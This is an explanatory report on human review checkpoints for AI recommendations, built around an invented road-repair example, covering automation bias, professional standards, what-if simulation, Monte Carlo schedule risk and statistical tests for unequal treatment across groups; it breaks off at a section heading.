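# Human review of AI recommendations before action: what-if simulation, bias testing and comparison with past projects

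## What a review checkpoint is

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend, for example, which applicant to interview, which invoice to query or which bridge to inspect first. Many also require a person to look at the recommendation before anyone acts on it. A review checkpoint is a fixed point at which a recommended action waits until a named person, the reviewer, approves, changes or rejects it. Changing or rejecting the recommendation is called an override.

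A checkpoint runs in a set order:

1. The AI system recommends an action.
2. The organisation holds the action.
3. The reviewer gathers evidence about the recommendation and decides.
4. The reviewer records the decision and the reasons for it.
5. The organisation carries out what the reviewer decided, which may be nothing.

The hold matters because an objection raised after the action can only limit the damage. The record lets someone else check later whether the overrides were sound. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Its template for organisations also has the overseer write down the rationale for later audits. The loop treats doing nothing as a possible decision, so a reviewer who approves a recommendation is accountable for that choice.

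Take an invented case. A city works department has 200 requests for road repairs. Its AI tool picks 60 of them and forecasts the cost and duration of each repair, and no crew goes out until the reviewer has decided. Three checks are open to that reviewer:

- With a what-if simulation, which means running a model of the world to estimate what would happen if the department took the recommended action or an alternative, the reviewer asks what repairing these 60 roads would do to the city's traffic and road surfaces, compared with repairing a different 60.
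- With a test for unequal treatment, the reviewer asks whether there is a disparity, that is, a difference between groups of residents in how often the tool selects their requests or in how often it errs about them.
- With a comparison with past projects, the reviewer asks whether each forecast fits a reference class, a set of completed repairs similar enough to the new one to show the usual range of costs and durations.

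A review checkpoint differs from validation, which takes place before the department starts using the tool and measures how well it does over many requests. A tool with a good average can still produce a bad list this month. Under monitoring, the tool would dispatch crews by itself and a person would step in when something looked wrong. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, call this arrangement "human-on-the-loop" and reserve it for low-risk systems. A checkpoint is closer to what they call "human-in-the-loop", as when an AI system screens candidates for a clinical trial and a researcher confirms the selection. An appeal comes last, when a resident complains that their street was left off the list. By then the department may have spent the money elsewhere.

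People can oversee a system before deployment, while it is running, or afterwards by auditing its decisions. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats oversight of the running system as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect.

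These boundaries can blur. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, from what they call systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and then has the system retrained or redesigned. They treat monitoring fairness between groups as systemic, because a single decision rarely shows a pattern. The road department can partly avoid this limitation because it decides on 200 requests at once. Its reviewer can look for a pattern before the first crew leaves, which isn't possible at a checkpoint that passes cases one at a time.

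### Two errors about advice

Automation researchers call it a commission error when a reviewer acts on a mistaken recommendation, and an omission error when a reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Both are known effects of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both errors from aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation, and evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis.

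*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment from the 1990s in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and they had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

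At six events where the aid stayed silent, students who had it missed 2.44 events on average, while students without it missed 0.18. At six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student never followed a contradicted instruction. The students estimated the aid's reliability at roughly 81%, when it was actually 94%, but their distrust did not lead them to check it at individual events.

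The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. The aid was right at 88 events, and its help there outweighed the harm it did at the other twelve. With a less reliable aid, the aided group could have done worse than the unaided one. The participants were students reacting within seconds, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often an official with a week to study a list would err. The two kinds of error are more likely to apply to that official than the rates are.

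In the road department, a commission error means approving a repair that should not be among the 60 recommended, or approving a sound repair on a forecast that is far too low. Omission errors mostly involve requests outside that list. If one of the 140 requests the tool passed over concerns a road that is about to collapse, a reviewer who opens only the 60 recommended files will not see it, however carefully they read. The hold therefore has to cover the whole choice among 200 requests, and the reviewer needs a way to examine the 140.

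### What project-management bodies ask for

Projects passed through approvals long before AI, but the profession's guidance on this kind of review is recent. In June 2026 the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional association based in the United States, published *The Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Portfolio, Program and Project Management* (2026), a 275-page document approved by ANSI, the American standards body. It sets out eight principles and five "performance domains", or areas of practice. In its press release, PMI (2026) described the standard as built around human oversight "at every stage". Pirozzi (2026), a contributor to the standard, adds in *On the First Global Standard for Artificial Intelligence in Project Management* that each domain comes with activities and outcome criteria. The standard covers AI both as a tool for managing projects and as something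 that projects deliver; the road department's tool is an example of the first.

In *The New AI Standard*, Walch (2026), who directs PMI's work on AI engagement, objects to reactive oversight, where someone glances at an output before sharing it or looks again only when it seems odd. Walch argues that organisations should instead set checkpoints where a person must exercise judgement, define escalation paths for uncertain or incomplete outputs, and settle who is accountable for the decision. They should also use the results to improve the process.

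That establishes where the judgement is made, who makes it and where doubtful cases go, but not what the reviewer should look at. PMI's description mentions practices for reviewing outputs, deciding what to escalate and choosing when to accept or override, but neither it nor the accounts by Walch and Pirozzi name a test for the reviewer to run. A department could therefore meet every item on Walch's list even if its reviewer only scrolled through 60 repairs and signed them off.

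*Five Ways to Make AI More Reliable on Your Projects*, an AI IQ Blog post by a practitioner who reviewed the standard, gives somewhat more specific advice based on the standard and personal experience. It says that before acting on a recommendation, a project manager should ask whether it fits the project's current situation, including whether priorities have changed or new risks have appeared that are not yet in the data. This is a loose check, but a real one. For example, a reviewer may know that a water main burst last week when the road tool's data may not include it. The post also recommends comparing forecasts with actual outcomes, which helps an organisation judge how far to trust the next forecast but comes too late to check the present one.

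The International Project Management Association (IPMA), a second professional body, issued its guidelines in September 2025. IPMA (2025) recommends that qualified people keep control of critical decisions and that a designated individual be accountable for each decision that involves AI. It advises project managers to "consider" a "human authority checkpoint" so that AI stays advisory in high-stakes areas. The term is close to what this report means by a review checkpoint, but "consider" is weak, and IPMA does not set out what the person at the checkpoint does. It does call for tests of accuracy and of bias by gender, race or socioeconomic status, but as periodic audits of the tool. An audit in the autumn might find that the road tool neglects one district, but it would not change the list approved in the spring.

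A third text, ISO's *Project, programme and portfolio management*, was still a draft in June 2026, when ISO's members were reviewing it as a proposed international standard. According to its abstract, it will give guidance on what to consider, including bias and transparency.

By contrast, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, contains specific questions that an auditor could answer with yes or no. They cover whether the reviewer's task description states that overriding is possible, whether there is a maximum workload per shift, whether the organisation records and analyses every override, and whether it inserts simulated anomalies to see if reviewers respond. The checklist mostly describes the conditions under which someone reviews, so the organisation must still work out what evidence would show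 that a particular recommendation is wrong. The road department uses the simulation, the disparity test and the reference class for this purpose.

There is little direct evidence from project work on whether such review helps. In *Artificial Intelligence in Technical Project Management*, Aschenbrenner (2026) collected 26 incidents from five project managers and found that they used AI mainly for support work, including preparing decisions. Aschenbrenner concludes that AI creates value only in combination with human validation, professional judgement and clear responsibility. This conclusion is based on the managers' experience, without a comparison of decisions made with and without human validation.

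### The argument for a checkpoint

Most of this guidance takes it for granted that a person at the checkpoint will reduce the number of wrong decisions. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. Errors in the recommendation can be made visible before the action.
2. The reviewer judges independently of the recommendation.
3. The reviewer has the time and the power to act on that judgement.
4. Overrides are, on average, better than the recommendations they replace.

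None of them is safe to assume. On visibility, the EDPS warns that flawed algorithms often produce subtle errors that even well-trained users miss. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The providers relied on oncologists to catch its mistakes, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS also draws on an older, underlying problem described in psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot redo the work and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A road official cannot rank 200 requests in their head using all the factors the tool uses. The official needs evidence from outside the tool, and the case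 for the three checks depends on whether they provide it.

Independence matters because a review adds little if it only repeats the recommendation. The EDPS regards a process as equivalent to an automated one when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, even if the organisation has formally assigned a human reviewer. Time and power matter just as much. Reviewers may hesitate to override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct, and Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

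The claim that overrides improve on the recommendations they replace gets the least attention, perhaps because it seems obvious. The EDPS borrows four conditions for effective oversight from other researchers: a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer could meet all four and still have worse judgement than the tool. Something like this happened in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining patients' gullets for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining that can precede cancer. The examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, while a correct suggestion led them to correct a wrong first judgement in about 8%. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first judgement even though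 the AI agreed with it.

The harm also depends on which premise fails. If errors stay invisible, or if the reviewer defers or has no power to act, the checkpoint mostly causes delay and a false sense of security. If the overrides are poor, it adds wrong decisions that the department would not otherwise have made. For example, the checkpoint allows a reviewer to replace a sound repair on the list of 60 with a worse one.

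## Simulating what would happen if the recommendation were followed

Human review can only prevent errors that the reviewer can see in advance. What-if simulation can help by estimating an action's consequences before the organisation acts. However, people also use "what-if" for a different analysis, which examines the AI system, not the outside world. A reviewer who asks for a what-if analysis may therefore get evidence about the AI system instead of the action's consequences.

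### Two meanings of "what-if"

In one sense, a what-if simulation shows how the AI's output would change if its inputs changed. Suppose the road tool has picked Mill Street for resurfacing, partly because 9,000 vehicles use it each day. In a sensitivity analysis, the reviewer enters 7,000 instead and checks whether Mill Street stays among the 60. Software can also search for a small change in the inputs that would have reversed the result and present it as a counterfactual explanation, such as "with three fewer complaints, the tool would not have picked Mill Street". He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, gave both methods to people assessing loan applications, who could edit an applicant's profile and see the AI's new prediction, or ask for the smallest change that would reverse the original one.

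The other meaning is simulating what would happen in the world. For a recommendation to resurface Mill Street, the simulation would estimate how long the closure would last, where the traffic would go, and what the surface would be like in five years. This takes a model of streets, crews and drivers, and doesn't have to involve the AI tool.

A recommendation can be stable when its inputs change and still lead to a bad result if followed. Suppose Mill Street stays on the list whatever plausible traffic count, surface age or number of complaints the reviewer enters, but the gas company plans to dig up the street in four months, so the new surface would be wasted. The tool has no input for utility works, so changing its existing inputs can't reveal the problem. An unstable recommendation can also be harmless. If two streets in nearly equal condition swap 60th and 61st place with every small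 change in the traffic count, the city loses almost nothing by repairing either one first. Sensitivity analysis is useful when the reviewer doubts a particular number, but it can't detect problems that depend on information missing from the data.

People easily confuse the two meanings. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some were told that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000, and some of those also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the prediction would have been higher if the friend had owned an office plant. Those who read explanations more strongly recommended acting on such factors than those who saw only the prediction. They did not rate the factors as better predictors of salary, so the explanations had changed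 their beliefs about causes specifically. In a second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations weakened the effect. In the road department, it may be true that the tool would have picked this street if there had been more complaints, but that is not evidence that complaints damage the asphalt.

### Simulation, stress test and pilot

A simulation of the world estimates a range of outcomes and how likely each is. In a stress test, the analyst chooses severe inputs, such as a doubled asphalt price and a month of rain, to see whether the plan would still work. The test does not estimate how likely those conditions are. A pilot is a real trial of part of the action, such as repairing three of the 60 roads and measuring what happens.

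Simulation avoids the cost and danger of a real trial, which *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making* gives as a reason to use it for comparing courses of action. The advantage of a pilot is that its results include the effects of causes nobody thought to model. But a pilot of three repairs would show the department how fast crews work and very little about traffic when the city closes 60 streets in one season.

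### How a Monte Carlo simulation works

Analysts usually simulate a schedule or budget with the Monte Carlo method. A computer simulates the project thousands of times with randomly drawn durations, costs and mishaps, then counts how often each result occurs. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the *Schedule Assessment Guide*, a standard official reference for doing this with schedules.

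The analyst starts with a model. For a schedule, the model lists every activity and which ones must finish before others can start. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* calls for the model to include all the work, because any activity can end up determining the finish date. A summary that combines many activities into a few long ones can hide the points where delays from different activities meet.

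The analyst next enters input distributions, such as a range of durations with probabilities for resurfacing Mill Street, say 8 to 20 days and most often 10, instead of a single duration. Past overruns are one source of such ranges. The analyst also enters threats and opportunities, each with a probability and an effect, and any branch of the schedule that occurs only sometimes, such as repeat work after a failed inspection.

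The analyst must then decide how closely the inputs move together. This step is easy to skip and can greatly change the answer. Suppose the forecasts for the 60 repairs are right on average, and the error in each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10,000. If the errors are independent, overruns on some streets offset savings on others. The standard deviation of the total is $10,000 × √60, or about $77,000, and a $200,000 reserve covers any overrun more than 99% of the time. If a single cause such as the price of asphalt drives all the errors, the standard deviation of the total is $600,000, and the same reserve is enough only about 63% of the time.

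The computer draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates the finish date and total cost, stores them and starts again. After several thousand runs, the analyst can see what share finished by any date or within any budget.

That share means little without a comparison. The department should run the same simulation for doing nothing and for the best alternative list it can find. Doing nothing has consequences too, because cracked roads keep getting worse. *Compared to what?*, a paper from KLU, a business university in Hamburg, explains that comparing option A with option B can show which is better but not whether A has any effect. It reviewed 958 experiments in leading management journals and found that two-thirds used designs that could not estimate the treatment's effect. The road reviewer needs both comparisons because the recommended list might do better than nothing but worse than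 a cheaper list. Using the same draws of weather and prices for every option also helps, because it keeps chance differences in those conditions from deciding which option looks best.

Finally, the department should set a threshold before anyone sees a result. GAO gives the example of an organisation that adopts a completion date with a 70% chance of being met, and so accepts a 30% chance of overrunning. The right level depends on how much risk the department is willing to take, so statistics can't determine it.

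### What a plan built from best estimates hides

A small case can be worked by hand. Before Mill Street can reopen, one crew must replace a drain while another rebuilds a retaining wall. Each task has an 80% chance of finishing by day 100. The street reopens on time only if both tasks are finished by then.

- If the tasks are independent, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64%.
- If they are fully dependent, so that a cause such as bad weather delays both or neither, the chance is 80%.
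- With a third independent task of the same kind, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%.

Dependence can also lower the chance of reopening on time. If the crews compete for one excavator, progress by one may delay the other. In the extreme case they never run late together, so the two 20% risks add up to 40% and the chance of reopening on time falls to 60%. Two independent tasks would each need about an 89% chance of finishing on time, the square root of 0.8, to give an 80% chance overall.

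A plan built from single best estimates shows none of this. It lists day 100 for both the drain and the wall, so the street reopens on day 100. Using averages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each task has an 80% chance of taking 90 days and a 20% chance of taking 130. Each then takes 98 days on average, and a plan built from those averages has the street reopening on day 98. But if the tasks are independent, both finish in 90 days only 64% of the time, and the average reopening date is day 0.64 × 90 + 0.36 × 130 = 104.4. The average is later than day 98 because the street can't reopen until both tasks are finished, so a delay in either one delays the reopening even if the other finishes early.

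Schedulers call this merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two paths that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a third such path lowers it to 22%. Real projects have many more paths. On a US Coast Guard ship in 2011, 57 activities led into the delivery milestone that most worried the shipbuilder. Even if each had been 99% likely to finish on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 57 would do so was about 56%. The programme had run no simulation, because the contract did not require one.

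GAO also simulated the construction of a veterans' medical centre in Las Vegas, which had 6,098 activities and an official deadline of August 29, 2011. The simulation gave a 50% chance of completion by March 1, 2012, and less than a 1% chance by October 20, 2011. The department accepted the building on December 14, 2011. The official date was too early, as the simulation had indicated, but the actual date fell between the simulation's 5th and 10th percentiles, so the forecast was probably too pessimistic. Alternatively, the builders may have reduced the risks, since the forecast assumed no further steps to do so. One project isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

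### Simulators that vet AI recommendations

Engineers have begun to place simulators between an AI system and the equipment it would control. Many use a digital twin, a computer model of a particular physical system that is kept up to date with data from that system. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes one for data centres. The twin simulates every action that the optimising software suggests, and any action that fails goes back to the optimiser with a new constraint that rules it out. The optimiser uses simplified equations, and *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) lists some of the effects they omit, including the build-up of heat and the time coolant takes to settle. Simulation is useful here because the twin includes causes that the optimiser ignores. A simulator built on the AI's own data and assumptions would add less.

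Those are designs, but *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) reports results from a working prototype with four virtual production lines, on which robots sort surgical instruments. An operator types a request, a language model helps turn it into candidate strategies, and the digital twin simulates them. Software discards any strategy that breaks a mandatory limit and presents the best remaining one to the operator, who accepts, revises or cancels it.

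Three of the eight batches of strategies that reached the simulator included one that the operator could adopt. When the operator asked for every line to sort at least 120 instruments an hour, all three candidates fell short and the system recommended none of them. A simulation should catch this kind of error, because each strategy looked reasonable until it was run. In another case, the operator asked for priority for instruments other than scissors, but the system turned this into "first come, first served", so the simulator tested the wrong strategy. A reviewer who looked only at the simulation's output could have approved a strategy the operator had not requested.

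Ko and Lin played the operators themselves, and they have not yet measured whether the twin reduces wrong decisions overall or how closely it matches a physical line. One strategy passed narrowly, with 91.6 instruments an hour against a requirement of 90, so a small error in the twin would be enough to change the result. The simulation took under three minutes on average, and the whole test process took about ten. That delay would be trivial for a road department but long for a stopped factory line.

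*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) shows how to handle a simulation result that looks good but lacks support. Tan fixed the criteria for a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing before running it. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks, and the simulated stresses were favourable. But the criteria also required evidence that the stresses would stay about the same if the simulation divided the part into finer pieces. That evidence was insufficient for some criteria, so those went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing.

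Developers of AI agents for electricity grids increasingly leave the calculations to separate numerical solvers, according to the review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026). Grid-Agent, one system the review covers, tests a remedy in an isolated environment and can undo it before accepting it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) suggests that operators should also be able to enter their own remedies and compare them with the recommended ones. The road department could easily do the same by having the reviewer draw up an alternative list of 60 before the simulation starts.

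### Whether what-if tools help people reject wrong advice

A simulator that automatically discards infeasible plans doesn't need a person to judge its output. At most checkpoints, though, a person looks at a what-if display and decides whether to follow the recommendation, and experiments on this have had discouraging results.

A study by He and colleagues had 306 people judge ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone, then saw the advice of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with the what-if tool, counterfactuals and three other kinds of explanation, and three more groups got the same material through a chat interface. When participants had been right at first and the AI was wrong, those without explanations kept their correct answer 57% of the time. This fell to 29% with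 the dashboard and 11% with a chat assistant powered by a language model. Overall accuracy was 62% without explanations and between 63% and 67% with them, and the differences were not significant. Together, the explanations made people less likely to keep a correct answer, but the design can't separate the effect of the what-if tool from that of the others.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of this problem when AI advice came with written explanations. The explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations of this kind can improve average results when the AI is usually right, but a reviewer's job is to catch the cases in which it is wrong.

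The effect of a counterfactual also depends on its form. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Counterfactuals that named a single alternative value for a feature had no significant effect. Those that gave a range of values led to better estimates and made people more willing to hand the decision to the AI. That was often sensible in this task, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. We can infer little from this about whether ranges would help anyone spot a bad recommendation.

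In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals more accurately, on average, than a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. The researchers warned participants that the model was imperfect and had them practise on 16 cases, with feedback on the true number of rentals. On new cases, participants' average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. Those who used an interactive assistant did no better than those given a page of fixed guidance. All participants had the explanations, the warning and the feedback, so their effects can't be separated.

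Earlier work suggests that the difference may depend on whether people get facts they can check without trusting the model. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people followed wrong advice less when the explanation made the mistake easier to see, for example by highlighting where an AI's route went over a wall. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice was better than another option, and found that people relied on wrong advice about as much as they did with ordinary explanations. A wall on a map and a true rental count can both be checked independently, but an account of the model's own reasoning doesn't give people such facts.

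People can also misread such displays. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found in nine interviews that people who wanted information an explanation did not contain often made up an answer from it without noticing. Some judged how important an input was from the shape of a curve that showed only how the prediction changed with that input. In a follow-up with 316 people, a chat tool that pointed out what an explanation could not support made them better at recognising such mistakes. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) reports that people who changed several things at once could not tell which change had caused the new result, so a reviewer should change one input at a time, at least at first.

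These experiments all concern explanations of an AI's output, whereas *What-if analysis and the illusion of control* (1991) tested what-if analysis of consequences in a simulated production-scheduling task. The analysis improved performance for about half the participants and made it worse for the rest. All but one believed it had helped, and such beliefs persisted even when feedback showed otherwise. So a department can't find out whether its simulator is useful by asking its reviewers.

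### Errors in the simulator

Running a simulation more times won't correct a model with the wrong causes in it. Even ten thousand draws will give only a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) gives the example of a power-flow calculation, which finds the steady voltages and flows in a grid for a given supply and demand. It cannot establish whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance, so a plan might pass the calculation and still cause a blackout. Likewise, if a road model calculates wear from traffic alone, a plan to lay a new surface over a broken drain will pass, and water will destroy the surface.

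A partial safeguard is to test the simulator on past events. The road department could feed in last year's repairs and compare the simulated closures and costs with the real ones. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), on a digital twin of UK airspace, distinguishes the accuracy of the input data from the accuracy of the twin's replay. Many developers publish too little for outsiders to run such tests. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey of twins used to train AI agents, found little detail about the simulations and no packages for reproducing the results.

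A simulator that matches the past may not stay accurate, because people react to what the department does. If it holds traffic on Mill Street at 9,000 vehicles a day, it will leave out the drivers who switch to the street once it is smooth, and the extra wear they cause. Residents who learn that complaints move a street up the list may complain more. Modelling such reactions requires uncertain assumptions about behaviour. The reviewer can at least run the comparison once with fixed traffic and once with drivers changing routes. If the same list is better both times, the uncertainty about drivers matters less to the decision.

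A simulation can also miss rare events, because it includes only the events that someone has entered. The Coast Guard programme had identified only one risk for a schedule with 3,920 remaining activities, which GAO considered improbably few. For the medical centre, the project executive listed 22 risks, and interviews with 14 people who knew the project added 11 more. Even if the model includes a sewer collapse with a 1-in-1,000 chance, the collapse will occur in about ten of 10,000 runs and barely change the average. A stress test is better for such cases, because the analyst can assume the collapse happens and see what follows.

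The reviewer can also spoil a sound simulation by trying scenarios until one supports the answer they wanted. If a bad recommendation has a 20% chance of passing in any one scenario, its chance of passing at least one of five independent scenarios is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real scenarios share many inputs, so the figure would usually be lower, though each extra scenario still tends to raise it. A reviewer who dislikes a sound recommendation can look for a scenario in which it fails in the same way. *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* found that people with higher expectations of success tended to prefer refining their existing model to building another, and that their inflated expectations were not associated with better decisions.

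GAO warns against shortening estimated durations just because someone prefers an earlier finish date. The road department can apply the same rule by writing down the main scenario, the alternatives and the threshold before the first run, and by keeping a record of every run. If the reviewer has a good reason to change an input, such as a new quote from the asphalt supplier, the department should rerun every option with the new value and keep both sets of results.

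## Testing recommendations for unequal treatment of groups

A simulation adds up effects across the whole city, so a list of repairs can score well in it even if one district gets far less than its share. The reviewer can't see this disparity in any single recommendation and has to compare groups of residents across the full batch.

Suppose 100 of the 200 requests come from district A and 100 from district B, and the tool picks 36 from A and 24 from B. If it picked 30 from each, six more of B's roads would get repairs, but nobody can say which six. Each of the 76 rejections in B may look reasonable by itself, because the road was slightly less worn or less busy than some other road. A reviewer could read all 200 files carefully, agree with every recommendation and still approve a list that neglects B.

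### Changing one case or counting them all

In a single-case test, the reviewer changes only the marker of group membership and reruns the tool. This is a sensitivity analysis like the one on Mill Street's traffic count, with the group as the input. The reviewer copies a request from district B, relabels it as coming from district A, leaves the other 199 requests unchanged and runs the tool again. If the request now makes the list, the tool is using the district itself. Most requests are too far from the cut-off for one label to move them on or off the list, so the reviewer should also compare the tool's scores and repeat the test on many requests.

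Researchers test hiring tools by swapping the names on otherwise identical résumés. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report that some systems discriminated significantly by gender and race in a simulated screening, especially against Black men. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an audit in which Google's Gemini refused to suggest occupations for any profile with a female name.

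Subtler effects are hard to tell from noise. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared AI summaries of résumés under different names and scored how much "agency" each summary gave the candidate. Two sentences scored 0.97 and 0.06, although both described a background in technology assessment as a good fit for the same job. A language model may also word its answer differently each time, so a reviewer should first ask the same question twice and see how much the answer varies.

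A tool can pass the single-case test and still treat groups unequally, because another input can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for the group. Suppose the road tool ignores the district but counts complaints made through the city's app, and fewer people in B use the app. Changing the district on a request then has no effect, but B's roads stay low on the list. Deleting the group marker from the data fails for the same reason. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites the researchers Drage and Mackereth, who argue that vendors' claims to have removed race and gender from AI models rest on a misunderstanding.

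A batch test compares the tool's results for each group over many cases. It detects the effect of proxies but doesn't show which input caused a gap or whether the cause is legitimate. It can also miss differences that cancel out. Suppose districts A and B each have 50 requests from streets of mostly homeowners and 50 from streets of mostly renters. In A, the tool picks 20 requests from owner streets and 10 from renter streets. In B, it picks 10 from owner streets and 20 from renter streets. The selection rate is 30% for each district and for each type of street overall, but it is 20% for renter streets in A and owner streets in B, and 40% for the other two groups.

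Neither test measures whether the tool makes good recommendations. If the department drew 60 requests by lot, both districts would have the same chance, but the worst roads would get no priority. *Fairness Is Not Enough* argues for auditing competence as well as bias, since a tool can look neutral just because it cannot tell strong candidates from weak ones.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

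The selection rate is the share of a group's cases that receive the favourable recommendation, here 36% for A and 24% for B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring or promotion procedure has an adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. This threshold is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate and does not establish discrimination. A road department can use the same calculation, but the rule has no legal force over road repairs.

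The ratio depends on which outcome the reviewer counts. The tool turned down 64% of A's requests and 76% of B's, a ratio of 0.84. The same list therefore would pass the rule if the reviewer counted refusals, although it fails when repairs are counted.

The ratio also ignores the number of cases, so it doesn't show how easily chance could produce the gap. To find out, the reviewer calculates how often a selection that ignored the district would produce a gap at least this large. The tool picked 30% of all requests. With 100 requests in each district, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.065. The actual difference is 0.12, which is about 1.85 standard errors (z ≈ 1.85). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. An exact count of the possible lists gives a figure nearer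 9%.

By convention, statisticians call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so this gap is not quite significant. That doesn't establish equal treatment, because even if the tool really did favour A by 36% to 24%, batches of this size would give a significant result less than half the time. The department can learn more by combining batches. If next month's list has the same split, the combined z is 2.62, and chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

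With small batches, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates is nearly useless. Suppose the tool picks 4 of 10 requests from group A and 2 of 10 from group B. The ratio is 0.5, but drawing six of the 20 requests by lot would produce a gap at least that large about 63% of the time. With very large batches, the ratio can look acceptable even when chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If a tool selects 36% of 10,000 cases in one group and 32.4% of 10,000 in another, the ratio is 0.9, but the z-statistic for the difference is about 5.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The reviewer needs to know both the size of the gap and how easily it could arise by chance.

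As with the scenarios in a simulation, the department should choose the groups before it sees the list. Even if the tool treats all groups equally, 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap.

### Whether need explains the gap

Even a gap that chance can't explain may have a good reason. Suppose the city's inspectors rated 72 of A's requests and 48 of B's as severe, and the tool picks half of the severe requests in each district and none of the others. It then picks exactly 36 requests from A and 24 from B. A gets more repairs because it has more bad roads, and the gap disappears once the reviewer takes severity into account.

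The explanation holds only if the severity records are accurate. Suppose B also has 72 severe roads, but its inspectors visit less often and have recorded only 48 of them. The tool still picks 24. A severe road then has a one-in-two chance of repair in A but only a one-in-three chance in B. The comparison by recorded severity would still look equal, because the reviewer would be using the same incomplete records as the tool.

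A site visit can reveal this, but no calculation on the existing data can. The department has 52 requests in B that its inspectors did not record as severe, and 24 of them would be severe. If an engineer visited ten of the 52 at random, they would find four or five severe roads on average, and the chance of finding none would be below 1 in 1,000. The engineer should also visit some of A's roads, in case the inspectors under-record severity everywhere.

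The reviewer also has to decide which explanations justify the gap. Severity of damage is a good reason to repair a road. The number of complaints through the app might explain the gap equally well, but if people in B complain less because fewer of them use the app, this shows how the disparity arises without justifying it.

### Error rates by group

Selection rates take no account of whether the tool was right. For that, the reviewer needs to know which roads really needed repair, and can then compare two rates:

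- The false negative rate is the share of a group's roads needing repair that the tool passes over.
- The false positive rate is the share of a group's roads not needing repair that the tool picks anyway.

In the example with missing records, the tool misses 36 of the 72 severe roads in district A (a false negative rate of 50%) and 48 of the 72 in district B (67%). The false positive rate is zero in both districts because every recommended road is severe. B's residents are worse off only because the tool misses more of their severe roads, so a reviewer who inspected just the 60 recommended roads would not discover the disparity.

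Reviewers can calculate selection rates as soon as the list arrives. Error rates take longer because someone has to check the condition of the roads the tool left out. Past repair decisions are a poor substitute for an inspection because, if those decisions were biased against B, the test would treat them as correct.

### Why the measures conflict

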